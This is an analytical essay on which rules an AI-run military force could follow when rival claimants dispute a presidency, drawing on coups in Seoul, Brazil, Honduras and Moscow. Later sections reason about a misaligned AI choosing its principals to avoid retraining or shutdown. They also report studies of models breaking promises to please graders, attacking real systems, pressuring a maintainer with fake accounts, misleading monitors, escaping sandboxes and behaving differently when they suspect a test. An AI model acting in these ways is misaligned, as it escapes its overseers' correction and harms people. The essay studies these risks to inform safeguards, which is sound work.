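Courts have found it harder to judge the people who helped with the formalities. In November 2026 the Supreme Court ordered a retrial for the former prime minister, Han Duck-soo, finding too little evidence that he meant to subvert the constitution when he proposed a cabinet meeting, according to The New Indian Express' *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister* (2026). But it upheld his conviction for his actions after the declaration, including seeking ministers' signatures.

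Hesitation did not reliably protect officers either. Amnesty International's *A 6-hour lesson from Korea* (2025) notes that the defence ministry honoured 15 service members for refusing or delaying unlawful orders. Kwak, who stopped short of the chamber, was still sentenced to nine years in September 2026, the lightest of the five commanders' sentences reported in The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026). One team of special prosecutors did not charge Colonel Cho because it decided that he had acted passively or refused his orders. The Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge* reports that a second team indicted him in August 2026 for sending troops towards the Assembly and not promptly withdrawing them. Engineers will have trouble specifying in advance when a machine should refuse an order if two teams of prosecutors can disagree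 for months about whether a colonel refused one.

### Brazil, 2022

President Jair Bolsonaro narrowly lost the election of 30 October 2022 to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva but stayed in office until 1 January. Police later found a draft decree in the house of Anderson Torres, Bolsonaro's former justice minister. It would have declared a "state of defence" at the headquarters of the electoral court. Brazil's constitution allows this emergency regime in a limited area when grave institutional instability threatens public order. The president must send the decree to Congress within 24 hours, and Congress then has ten days to decide on it.

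The draft would have replaced the body that certified Bolsonaro's defeat with a commission to review the election. His defence ministry would have had the largest bloc on the commission, with eight of the 17 members, including the chair.

According to testimony at his trial, Bolsonaro and his defence minister discussed emergency measures with the service commanders that December. The air force commander, Carlos de Almeida Baptista Junior, testified that Admiral Almir Garnier offered the navy's forces, but that he himself and the army commander, General Marco Antônio Freire Gomes, refused. Baptista Junior also recalled Freire Gomes telling Bolsonaro that he would have to arrest him if he went ahead. Freire Gomes gave a milder account of that conversation. Bolsonaro never signed a decree.

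If he had, a force that carried out every emergency decree until Congress rejected it would have occupied the electoral court, possibly for more than a week. Checking Bolsonaro's credentials would not have helped, because he was still the undisputed president. The plan failed earlier because he needed the commanders' support and had to ask for it, and two of them refused. A president with an AI force might not have to ask anyone. This suggests, though only by inference, that part of the protection against a manufactured emergency comes from having to explain it to people who can say no.

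On 8 January 2023, a week after Lula took office, Bolsonaro's supporters stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace. Many hoped the disorder would bring in the army. Article 142 allowed Lula to put the army in charge of law and order, but he declined and placed the capital's police under a federal official instead. Police cleared the buildings that evening. A force that deployed automatically whenever rioters seized a government building would have sent in the soldiers that many of these rioters wanted, though under Lula's command.

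In September 2025 a Supreme Court panel convicted Bolsonaro and seven others by four votes to one, and sentenced him to 27 years and three months. Garnier received 24 years. Freire Gomes and Baptista had appeared as witnesses. Justice Luiz Fux, who had written the 2024 opinion denying the army a moderating role, dissented. He argued that the court had no jurisdiction and that Bolsonaro had at most contemplated a coup.

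### Honduras, 2009

President Manuel Zelaya of Honduras wanted to hold a poll on 28 June 2009 about whether to hold a vote on a constituent assembly, which could have written a new constitution. Courts ruled the poll illegal. Zelaya told the army to distribute the ballots anyway, and dismissed General Romeo Vásquez Velásquez when he refused. The Supreme Court ordered the general reinstated the next day. On 26 June one of its justices secretly ordered the armed forces to arrest Zelaya and bring him before the court, but the army did not carry out the order as written.

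Soldiers took Zelaya from his house early on 28 June and flew him to Costa Rica, although the constitution forbids expelling any Honduran. Congress then heard a resignation letter attributed to Zelaya, who called it a forgery, and made its own president, Roberto Micheletti, head of state. The army's chief lawyer, Colonel Herberth Inestroza, soon admitted to journalists that the expulsion had broken the law but said it had prevented bloodshed. The Supreme Court's president cleared the commanders in January 2010.

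Under Honduran law, a judge could order a president's arrest and Congress could fill a vacancy, but the constitution no longer contained a clear procedure for impeachment. If Zelaya had been jailed in the capital, he would still have been president, with a right to a hearing. His absence in Costa Rica made it much easier for Congress to treat the office as vacant.

A strictly rule-following force would have done better than these officers at this step, because it would have taken Zelaya to the judge. But it would still have seized an elected president at home on one justice's secret order, and a faction that controlled that justice could have used the force again. The case is a useful counterexample to Seoul because human discretion caused harm here.

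### Narrow triggers and broad standards

Lawyers distinguish rules, which settle most of the answer in advance, from standards, which leave much of it to whoever applies them. "Deploy if the proclamation carries the prime minister's signature" is a rule, while South Korea's requirement of a crisis that makes it "significantly difficult to perform administrative and judicial functions" is a standard.

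A machine can apply a narrow rule quickly, but a faction can see exactly what it has to produce to trigger that rule. Adding conditions makes this harder, though a faction can also forge the documents or replace the officials that those conditions depend on. A standard that requires an actual crisis is harder to satisfy with forged paperwork, but applying it means deciding whether the president or the parliament is right about the state of the country. An AI force that decided this in ten minutes would be acting as an arbiter, on a question that took the Constitutional Court four months, with evidence and arguments from both sides.

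South Korea's government has run into the same problem with human soldiers. In June 2026 its defence ministry was considering a system in which soldiers could object to a doubtful order, have its legality assessed and in some cases refuse it, according to Asia News Network's *Can South Korean soldiers refuse unlawful orders?* (2026). An advisory committee wanted clear criteria for an unlawful order and immunity for those who refuse one, The Asia Business Daily reports. Yoo Yongwon, an opposition lawmaker, objects that such a right could weaken the command system (The Asia Business Daily's *Yoo Yongwon Warns Amendment Allowing Soldiers to Refuse Illegal Orders Could Undermine*). He has a point if refusal depends on each soldier's reading of the constitution, but if it depends on clear criteria, a careful plotter can draft orders that pass as lawful under them.

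Narrow rules seem to work better as reasons to stop than as reasons to act. Colonel Kim's airspace rule delayed a coup and could not have started one. But it could also have delayed a rescue, and people can die when a refusal is mistaken, so the example supports strict rules on actions against political institutions more than on everything an army does.

### What the remedies cost in a real emergency

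Requiring independent bodies to confirm an emergency makes it harder to fake. It also makes a real one easier to miss. Suppose that three bodies can confirm, that plotters have a 10 per cent chance of controlling any one of them, and that in a real emergency any one of them has a 10 per cent chance of being unable to respond. If these chances are independent:

| Confirmations needed | Chance that a fake emergency passes | Chance that a real one goes unconfirmed |
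|---|---|---|
| One of three | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.1% | 27.1% |

Requiring two of three institutions to confirm an emergency is less reliable than it looks, because their failures are rarely independent. One party may control both the cabinet and the legislature, and one missile strike may disable every institution in the capital. In South Korea, the National Assembly was a stronger check on President Yoon than his ministers were, because he had appointed the ministers, while the Assembly's majority would have lost its power under martial law. One body that would lose something in a false emergency is therefore a better check than several that answer to the president. But such a body may also refuse to confirm a real emergency out of hostility to him.

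In Seoul, a three-hour wait before soldiers could move against the Assembly would have left enough time for the vote. How risky such a delay is depends on whether other forces can respond. Brazil's police managed without the army in January 2023, but Moscow's police had already withdrawn when Yeltsin needed troops in October 1993. No country can accept a three-hour wait during a foreign attack, so the rule would need an exception for such attacks. Yoon's drone flights show how a president might try to trigger that exception.

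Automatic expiry stops a temporary power from becoming permanent. A draft amendment to South Korea's constitution would have ended martial law unless the Assembly approved it within 48 hours, according to The Standard's *South Korea parliament drops constitutional amendment vote tied to martial law*. *Constitutional amendment on martial law powers fails in South Korea* (Son, 2026) reports that it failed in May 2026 when the main opposition party boycotted the vote, leaving only 178 of the required 191 lawmakers present. Expiry would have come too late in December 2024, because President Yoon would have won in the first three hours if the blockade of the Assembly had succeeded. A president can also declare a new emergency when the old one lapses. Prosecutors alleged that after the Assembly voted to lift martial law, Yoon told a commander he could declare it two or three more times. In a real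 war, a scattered parliament might miss the deadline, and an AI force would then lose its powers during the fighting. A law could reduce that risk by letting bans on politics expire while keeping the power to fight an invader.

The strongest protection is a limit on domestic use that no legal trigger can lift, such as a ban on soldiers entering parliament or detaining legislators, judges and election officials. A force could follow such a limit without knowing whether martial law was valid. South Korea adopted a weaker version in July 2025, when it barred soldiers and police from entering the Assembly without the speaker's approval (International IDEA's *Government revises martial law rules to limit executive overreach* (2025)). The same law requires the government to send the Assembly the minutes of the cabinet meeting and protects lawmakers' access during martial law, according to The Asia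 Business Daily's *Kwon Hyangyeop*. Because the speaker can lift the ban on entry, a faction would have reason to capture the speaker or install a rival one.

An absolute ban would remove that incentive, but it would also apply when parliament needed rescuing. In February 1981 about 200 Spanish civil guards stormed the lower house in Madrid and held its members, including the speaker, for some 18 hours. If similar rebels seized a parliament that an AI force could never enter, they would be safe from that force inside, and human police would have to remove them.

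## How a misaligned AI could use a dispute to choose its own principals

A misaligned AI force is one that pursues aims its designers and lawful commanders did not intend. If rival claimants to the presidency competed for its obedience, it could back whichever one suited those aims and present this as loyalty to the lawful president. No AI system has done this, and the relevant experiments tested other things, so the concern rests on argument.

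### Why a dispute could hide disobedience

When everyone agrees who is president, disobedience is fairly easy to spot. If the president orders a drone unit back to base and it stays where it is, engineers investigate. When two people claim the presidency, the unit can refuse any order on the grounds that it came from a usurper. A misaligned system that backs claimant A because A has promised to expand the AI programme would behave just like an honest system that had read the election law and concluded that A won.

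Some invented numbers show how much evidence is lost. Suppose investigators begin by thinking there is a 5 per cent chance that the system is misaligned. In ordinary times, an honest system wrongly refuses a clear order 1 per cent of the time, and a misaligned one refuses an order it dislikes 50 per cent of the time. If it refuses such an order, the chance that it is misaligned becomes:

0.05 × 0.5 ÷ (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 72 per cent

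In a dispute where the law is unclear, an honest system might back A half the time, while a misaligned one that prefers A always does. If it backs A, the chance becomes:

0.05 × 1 ÷ (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.5) = 9.5 per cent

The choice also affects who investigates afterwards. If A wins, A appoints the defence secretary and controls the engineers who could retrain the system or switch it off. A also has little reason to ask whether the system had motives of its own. In this sense the system would have chosen its own principals. A grateful winner may reward a human arbiter with a cabinet post, as happened with General Reyes in the Philippines. An AI might instead gain something like a promise not to replace it.

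### What the system would need

The system would need aims that extend beyond its current task and that one claimant would serve better than the other. Even a tendency to avoid modification, acquired in training, would give it a reason to prefer the claimant who planned to leave it unmodified.

It would also need real discretion over whom to obey. A system told to obey "the lawful government" has a lot more of this than one that checks signatures against a fixed list, which has almost none. But even a system with a fixed list has some discretion in how it carries out orders. An AI planner could accept every properly signed order and still schedule transport so that one side's troops arrived too late, then give an excuse as hard to disprove as Grachev's for his slow armoured column.

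Finally, the AI would need enough capability to affect the outcome. Controlling weapons would be the obvious way, but software that only summarises intelligence might be enough, since officers tend to join the side they expect to win and its summaries could shape that expectation. Systems with modest powers may also matter more in combination. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) argues that permissions officials approve separately can together defeat a lawful order to stop.

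### Honest error and planted loyalty

An AI force could back the wrong claimant without any aims of its own. It might make an honest error, such as misreading an election law or relying on a forged ruling. Or someone at the supplier might have secretly trained it to favour a particular politician, in which case people would be using it to take power.

Clearer rules should reduce honest errors, and a system that has made one should change course when a court corrects it. Auditing the people who trained a model may uncover a loyalty someone planted in it. Neither clearer rules nor an audit would reliably remove a preference that nobody meant to create.

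The bias test described earlier, which swaps the claimants' names and parties in a simulated dispute, could expose planted loyalty to a person. But it could easily miss misalignment, because a misaligned system may not care about names or parties. Engineers would also need to swap the claimants' plans for the AI, so that the one who promised to keep it in the first run promised to replace it in the second. If that swap changed how the system interpreted the election law, they would have good reason to suspect misalignment.

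### The dilemma of legitimacy clauses

If a usurper seizes the capital and the valid command keys, an AI force that has to obey whoever holds the registered keys will carry out the usurper's orders. Human officers might hesitate, as several did in Seoul in 2024. To keep some of that protection, designers could add a legitimacy clause that lets the AI stop obeying principals whose power is illegitimate. Anthropic's constitution for Claude contains something similar.

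A misaligned AI could use the same clause to escape control just by concluding that the president was illegitimate, and a disputed succession would supply respectable arguments for that conclusion. Without the clause, however, the AI would obey whoever holds the keys, even a usurper. The right choice depends partly on how often usurpers get the keys. If they rarely do, even a low rate of wrongful refusals could do more harm than the clause prevents.

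*A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) proposes, as a compromise, training AI systems to see themselves as stewards of human choices. Such a system would accept human decisions about its own operation, including shutdown, when they were legitimate and, by default, when their legitimacy was unclear. If it judged a shutdown illegitimate, it could object openly, refuse to take part in harm, and alert the people at risk or those with legitimate authority. The proposal is strict about shutdown because an AI's belief that its own shutdown would harm humanity is the judgement "most exposed to self-serving bias". An AI's judgement about who is president would be exposed to the same bias if one claimant planned to shut it down.

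The proposal works less well with two claimants. If the force accepts every shutdown order, either claimant can disable the units protecting the other. The system also has to decide who holds legitimate authority before it can alert them. Researchers have done little work on this problem, even for office software. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on AI assistants, treats conflicts among several principals as a direction for future work. It points to proposals based on social choice theory, the study of how groups combine their members' preferences. Those proposals might help colleagues who share an assistant, but rival presidents are unlikely to accept a formula that compromises between them.

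### Stopping or taking a side

A narrower clause would let the AI stop obeying a claimant but never act for the other. With the odds from the earlier example, a misaligned force that preferred claimant A but had orders to obey claimant B could raise A's chance of governing from 20 to 90 per cent by changing sides, but only to 60 per cent by just ceasing to obey B.

A system could favour one of two rival claimants, A and B, by choosing when to stop obeying orders. It might carry out all of A's orders while A was in command, then stop over doubts about legitimacy as soon as B took over. Requiring it to stop for both claimants or for neither would make this harder.

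Stopping is also easier to undo, since people can restart a grounded drone after a court rules. But it helps whichever side is stronger without the army, and units running the same model might all stop together, including those defending the border. If nobody can verify a system's aims, stopping is still usually safer, because it at least keeps the machine from attacking anyone on its own judgement.

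### Models taught that their grader and their users disagree

The closest experiment is in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), which studied language models whose authorities wanted incompatible things. In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. As a side effect, a model may learn to do whatever the grader rewards instead of what its developers want. Its behaviour looks the same either way as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Similarly, a force's years of obedience to one president would not show whom it would obey if two people claimed the office.

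The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety group Apollo Research, separated the two by giving models false beliefs. They generated thousands of fake documents, such as news articles and internal memos. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader wanted one thing and another authority wanted the opposite, and a second copy on documents in which those wishes were reversed. The researchers could then see whose wishes the model followed. The other authorities were the users, OpenAI's leaders and, for comparison, an invented EU law that a model had little reason to care about.

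Researchers tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. Most of the disagreements between authorities were about trivial points of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more often with the grader against each of the other authorities. Their choices changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and leaders.

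Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then either keep the promise or break it to finish its task. In both conditions, the documents described OpenAI's leaders as wanting the opposite of what the grader wanted.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when taught that the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when taught that the grader rewards honesty |
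|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it learned anything from the documents, so most of the change came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. In one example the researchers picked out, it recalled that the leaders would treat a broken promise as a failure, called its plan "explicit deception", and carried it out anyway.

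So a model can know what its developers want and still follow whatever controls its reward. The military equivalent would be a system that followed the claimant it expected to control its future training. But nobody in the experiment disputed who led OpenAI, and the grader was not a rival for the leadership. The evidence that the tendency grows comes from one training run of one model family, mostly on short coding tasks. The extra training on fake documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways.

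The method could help test an AI force. Engineers could teach one copy of a military model that claimant A would retrain it and claimant B would leave it alone, teach another copy the reverse, and then ask both who had won the same disputed election. A capable model would be less likely to recognise this as a test than if the question included the claimants' plans.

### Models that explained away the evidence

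A system with no interest in politics could still back the wrong claimant if it read unclear evidence in whatever way let it continue its task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Claude models doing something like this. In four incidents, they broke into real outside systems during security exercises. They had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them.

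In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic later showed each piece of output from the incident in isolation to separate copies of the model, which judged 79 per cent of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence as real in only about 1 per cent of its actions.

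Anthropic also reran the incident from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan. With stronger signs that the target was real, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. It still went beyond the limits of the exercise about 45 per cent of the time, roughly as often as before. When Anthropic added a line stating explicitly that the host was on the public internet, the model stopped uploading the package by its original route, but in 22 per cent of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

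That last result is encouraging for ordinary command, because a superior can usually settle a doubt with a plain answer, but no such answer exists in a contested succession. A model that can explain away evidence about whether a website is real could probably also explain away evidence about a disputed vote count, with lawyers on each side supplying arguments.

Asking the system to justify its choice might not help much. When Mythos 5 admitted that its actions might do real harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it fell back on claiming certainty in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7 per cent. Its reasoning also misled an automatic monitor, which flagged about 1 per cent of its actions with access to the reasoning and about half without it. An AI force's legal argument for its choice of president might mislead an official who relied on it in the same way.

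Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in these incidents, no coordination with other systems and no attempt to hide evidence. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31 and 33 per cent. Those two acted this way only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were fake.

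A separate incident in July 2026 involved more deception. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing Mythos 5 when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). Nobody was harmed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then recreated the exercise in simulation. The model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

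### Models that suspect a test

Rehearsing a dispute between rival presidents may not show how an AI force would treat them in a real one, because a model that suspects a rehearsal may behave differently. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96 per cent of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

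A model that suspects it is being tested does not necessarily act differently. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic's study of the model's internal workings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, but showed little about how this awareness changed its behaviour. A small, tentative experiment by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a large effect in a related model. On a task designed to tempt models to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions began with a statement that the task measured agents' behaviour. The previous version, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57 per cent of runs without the statement and 53 per cent with it.

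Recent models are also better at getting past monitors. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技 on AISI's findings, describes a test in which researchers told models to escape from a weak simulated sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. When Mythos 5.2 tried, it escaped 45 per cent of the time without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, and the version tested had its safeguards switched off. The test measured the model's ability to escape when told to, so it doesn't show whether the model would choose to do so.

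Contested presidencies are so rare that almost any rehearsal of one would look like a test. A model might follow the courts in every rehearsal and then favour a claimant in a real dispute. It might also mistake a real dispute for an exercise and take less care, especially if it suddenly received orders from two presidents. Mythos 5 made a similar mistake when it took the real internet for a simulation.

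### How far this is from political strategy

A sceptic can accept all of these results and still find the worry far-fetched. Picking the quotation marks a grader likes, or attacking a software repository to win an exercise, is very different from choosing a president. To choose its principals deliberately, a system would need a lasting preference about who governs, a good forecast of how each claimant would treat it, and the ability to conceal both. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later, as "largely theoretical at present capability levels".

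The incidents also suggest that an AI could favour one side of a dispute without intending to. A reminder of the exercise's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of reruns when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40 per cent when the model had taken three more steps since. A system that behaved this way might keep carrying out the previous commander's orders regardless of who had lawful authority, which would help incumbents.

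These objections work well against the idea of a machine with a political plan, but less well against the more modest possibility that a system slightly prefers one outcome and interprets ambiguous evidence to fit. Mythos 5 did roughly that when its only apparent goal was to finish its task. Better training can reduce the problem. On Anthropic's ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, a version of Mythos 5 with more practice in accepting limits averaged about 2.8, compared with about 4.1 for the released model. But those scores come from simulations, and a model that suspects it is being tested may do better in a simulation than in a real dispute.

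## Comparing rules an AI force could follow

How much harm a misaligned system could do in a disputed succession depends on how much its rules leave it to decide. Engineers could give an AI force at least six different rules about whom to obey:

1. Chain of command: obey any authenticated order that comes down through the registered commanders.
2. Named body: obey whoever a particular court or electoral body declares to be in office.
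3. Effective control: obey whoever actually runs the country.
4. Stand-down: take no part in domestic affairs while authority is contested, but keep defending the country against foreign attack.
5. Officers' consent: act only if designated human officers agree.
6. Own judgement: let the AI decide which claimant is legitimate, then obey that one.

Nobody has tried any of these rules on an AI force in a real crisis. The table applies them to three crises that human soldiers faced and to a hypothetical one in which a foreign power attacks while two people claim the presidency. The entries are inferences that assume everybody except the force would have behaved as they did.

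| Rule | Moscow, 1991 | Moscow, 1993 | Côte d'Ivoire, 2010–11 | Foreign attack during a disputed succession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of command | Obey the plotters | Obey Yeltsin | Obey Gbagbo | Obey whoever is still registered; no answer if the entry has expired |
| Named body | No answer: no court ruled before the coup collapsed | Side with parliament and Rutskoi | Obey Gbagbo if the body is the Constitutional Council, Ouattara if it is the electoral commission | No answer until the body rules |
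| Effective control | Obey the plotters at first; no answer by the second night | Obey Yeltsin; no answer on the night of 3 October | Obey Gbagbo in the south; no answer once Abidjan was a battlefield | No answer if nobody controls the capital |
| Stand-down | Stay in barracks | Stay in barracks | Stay in barracks, but perhaps fight French and UN troops | Fight the invader; no answer on who directs the war |
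| Officers' consent | Enter Moscow; no answer on storming the White House | Hold back, then obey Yeltsin | Obey Gbagbo until his generals desert him | Fight, if the officers respond in time |
| Own judgement | Probably refuse the plotters, if it knew Gorbachev was well | No predictable answer | Probably obey Ouattara | No predictable answer |

### Where the rules back the wrong side

The chain-of-command rule is closest to current American policy. *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn't know that yet* (Washington Examiner, 2026) describes that policy as moving faster "without breaking the constitutional chain of command". In 1991 this rule would have put an AI force under the control of the men holding the president captive, because Marshal Yazov's orders were genuine. Human soldiers entered Moscow on the same orders, so an AI force might have made the main difference on the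 second night. With machines he could count on, Yazov would have had one less reason to call off the attack on Moscow's White House.

In 1993, when the real army shelled parliament, a force following the named-body rule would have sided with parliament, which was probably the better reading of the constitution. But in 2010 it would have backed Laurent Gbagbo, who had lost the election, because the Constitutional Council had the final word and declared him the winner. A force that followed the electoral commission would have obeyed the real winner. But drafters have to choose the body years before they can know whether it will stay honest, and they would have had little reason to choose the commission over a council whose decisions the constitution made final.

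A force that literally followed the rule of effective control would have to obey a foreign army that took the capital and ran the country from there. Designers could exclude foreigners, but an invader could then install a local politician.

An AI force that needed officers' consent would have repeated much of what human armies did, including staying loyal to Gbagbo for months. The main advantage of this rule is that it keeps people who can refuse orders. Ghiotto argues that the military should be the final check on a president who uses it unlawfully, now that the US Supreme Court has given presidents broad immunity from prosecution. That check is weak if a president can keep asking officers until one agrees. Suppose each officer has a 30 per cent chance of agreeing to an unlawful order, independently of the others. If any one of ten officers can approve it, the chance that at least one does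 is 97 per cent. Requiring three particular officers to approve it lowers the chance to about 3 per cent, at least until the president replaces them.

An AI that judged the claims itself would probably have done best in Côte d'Ivoire, where the United Nations had checked the tally sheets. Moscow in 1993 would have been much harder, because a court ruling supported one side and a referendum supported the other. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that models disagree more about whether conduct complies with a rule when the rule is ambiguous. It also shows that following rules can lead a model to a bad result. When GPT-4 was asked to act as a lift controller bound by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, it decided to lock a couple in the lift for their own safety. The paper proposes rewriting ambiguous rules and telling the model which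 method of interpretation to use. Both would make the model's choices more predictable, but the choice of method might also determine which claimant became president.

One objection to the comparison is that politicians would have behaved differently if they had known the rule. Yeltsin might never have dissolved parliament if the army had been certain to follow the Constitutional Court, but he could also have replaced the judges first. The comparison also uses unusually hard cases, since all six rules would normally lead a force to obey the same president. But a country needs a rule about contested authority mainly for hard cases.

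### Whom standing down helps

The stand-down rule affects the two claimants very unequally, even though it applies to both in the same way. It looks modest because the force has to decide only whether the presidency is in dispute, not who is president.

In three past crises, a force that stayed in barracks would have helped the side with more armed followers of its own. In August 1991 it would have hurt the emergency committee, which was relying on the army's tanks to hold Moscow. On the night of 3 October 1993 it would have helped parliament, whose armed supporters were on the streets. In Côte d'Ivoire it would have helped Alassane Ouattara by making the northern rebels' march on Abidjan easier. Parties that know this have a reason to build militias before an election.

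Plotters inside the force would gain even more from a stand-down rule. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, the researcher Tom Davidson says that secretly controlling 10 per cent of an AI army would be enough if the other 90 per cent "defer to inaction" in a constitutional crisis. Plotters in a human army have to convince the rest of it that they have already won, which is difficult and often fails. Plotters in an AI army with a stand-down rule would not need to do this.

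In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar tentatively suggest a partial fix, which is to ban autonomous weapons from firing on their own country's citizens. The weapons could still fight foreign invaders and, inside the country, other AI systems, so the 90 per cent could stop the 10 per cent. But the loyal units would first have to identify the rebel machines, and the rebels could accuse them of the same thing. Only the human army would be responsible for putting down a human insurrection, so a country that had replaced its soldiers with machines would have no force to send. The ban keeps soldiers who can refuse orders, but it also returns the choice between two presidents to the generals.

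### Switching the force off and on

A faction that is stronger without the army has a reason to start a dispute. If any rival oath counted as a dispute, a defeated candidate could neutralise the force by taking an oath in front of a crowd. Designers could count only rivals backed by an official body. The certificates that Donald Trump's supporters signed after the 2020 election would have failed that test, but the backing of one friendly governor would have been enough to pass it. A foreign government planning sabotage might also find it easier to bribe one official than to fight the force. A stricter test makes these tricks harder, but it also keeps the force serving the incumbent through some real disputes.

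Somebody also has to declare the dispute over. The claimants cannot have that power, since each would use it at once, and if the AI had it, the AI would be judging their claims. One option is to wait until the official bodies agree. In Côte d'Ivoire, the Constitutional Council did not proclaim Ouattara president until 4 May 2011, so a force following this rule would have stayed out of the whole war. In Russia, Yeltsin suspended the Constitutional Court within days of shelling parliament, and a force that counted only the bodies still operating would have treated this as agreement. A time limit would avoid an endless wait, but a claimant who expected to benefit when it ran out would refuse to settle until then.

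### What counts as a foreign attack

Under the exception for foreign defence, whether foreign troops are invaders may depend on who the president is, because a lawful president can invite them in. When West African soldiers entered the Gambia in January 2017, Adama Barrow saw them as helping the president, while Yahya Jammeh saw them as invaders. Unlike General Badjie, an AI force with orders to repel any foreign army would have fought for Jammeh. In Abidjan in 2011, it might have fired on the French and UN forces that were attacking Gbagbo's strongholds.

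Ukraine was attacked in 2014 while its presidency was in dispute. President Viktor Yanukovych fled Kyiv in February, and parliament removed him with 328 votes, ten short of what the constitution required for impeachment. Russian soldiers without insignia then seized Crimea. On 3 March Russia showed the UN Security Council a letter in which Yanukovych, writing as president, asked for Russian troops. If a Ukrainian AI force had followed a rule of accepting foreign soldiers invited by the president, it would have had to decide whether Yanukovych was still president before it could tell whether the country was under attack.

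Designers could have the force treat all foreign troops as attackers unless both claimants had consented to them. That rule would have given the right result in Crimea, but it would have protected Jammeh and Gbagbo. Designers would also have to decide how far defence goes. Shooting down missiles and holding a border need little political direction, whereas bombing the enemy's ports, accepting a ceasefire or using nuclear weapons would normally need a president's decision. The narrowest rule would let the force only repel attacks, but an enemy who knew that nobody could order a counter-attack would have a good reason to strike during a disputed succession.

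### AI that follows the law

Another approach is to make AI refuse illegal orders from anyone. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents in high-stakes roles, above all in government, should be loyal to their principals only within the law. It calls agents without this limit "AI henchmen". Human officials obey the law partly because they fear prosecution or lawsuits, but a henchman would mostly try to keep its boss out of trouble. Would-be dictators also need soldiers and civil servants, who may refuse to cooperate, and henchmen could replace them.

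This rule works well for an order that would be illegal whoever gave it, but less well when an order is lawful only if the sender is president. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open how an AI should decide such uncertain questions. If it relied on its own reading of the law, it might reach "radically unorthodox legal conclusions", or find that the law had no answer. They find it more appealing to have the AI predict how a court would rule, though courts never hear cases on many of the rules that bind a president. The prediction must also ignore the possibility that judges could be bribed or threatened. American federal judges sometimes have to predict how a state's highest court would decide, and they could not properly base that prediction on a judge being easy to bribe.

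Côte d'Ivoire shows how much depends on that last condition. An accurate forecast of the Constitutional Council's ruling would have favoured Gbagbo, while a forecast of how honest judges would have ruled would have favoured Ouattara, or at most a new election. Davidson similarly suggests in the interview that an AI could predict the Supreme Court's judgment on the assumption that the judges act in good faith. Otherwise, judges who wanted to stage a coup could order the AI to help them. Forethought gives the same warning about any committee with the power to interpret an AI's rules.

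But a force that followed the ruling honest judges would have given, instead of the actual ruling, would have to decide for itself that the real judges were dishonest, which is close to judging the claimants directly. Defenders could reply that human armies already have this discretion. Forethought points out that soldiers would be unlikely to support a supreme court that baselessly claimed the powers of the legislature and the executive. The reply is strongest for rulings as extreme as that one. In a closer case, such as Moscow in 1993, each side could accuse the judges of bad faith, and a misaligned AI could agree with whichever accusation suited it.

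Law-following AI would have other problems if two people claimed the presidency. In the United States, a president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, so two claimants could each issue their own. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether Congress could require an AI to refuse such an interpretation. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, ask whether such an AI should follow a law's text or its purpose. In Moscow in 1993 the constitution's text favoured parliament, but Yeltsin's supporters could have argued that its purpose was to let the people choose their government, and that he was offering them an election.

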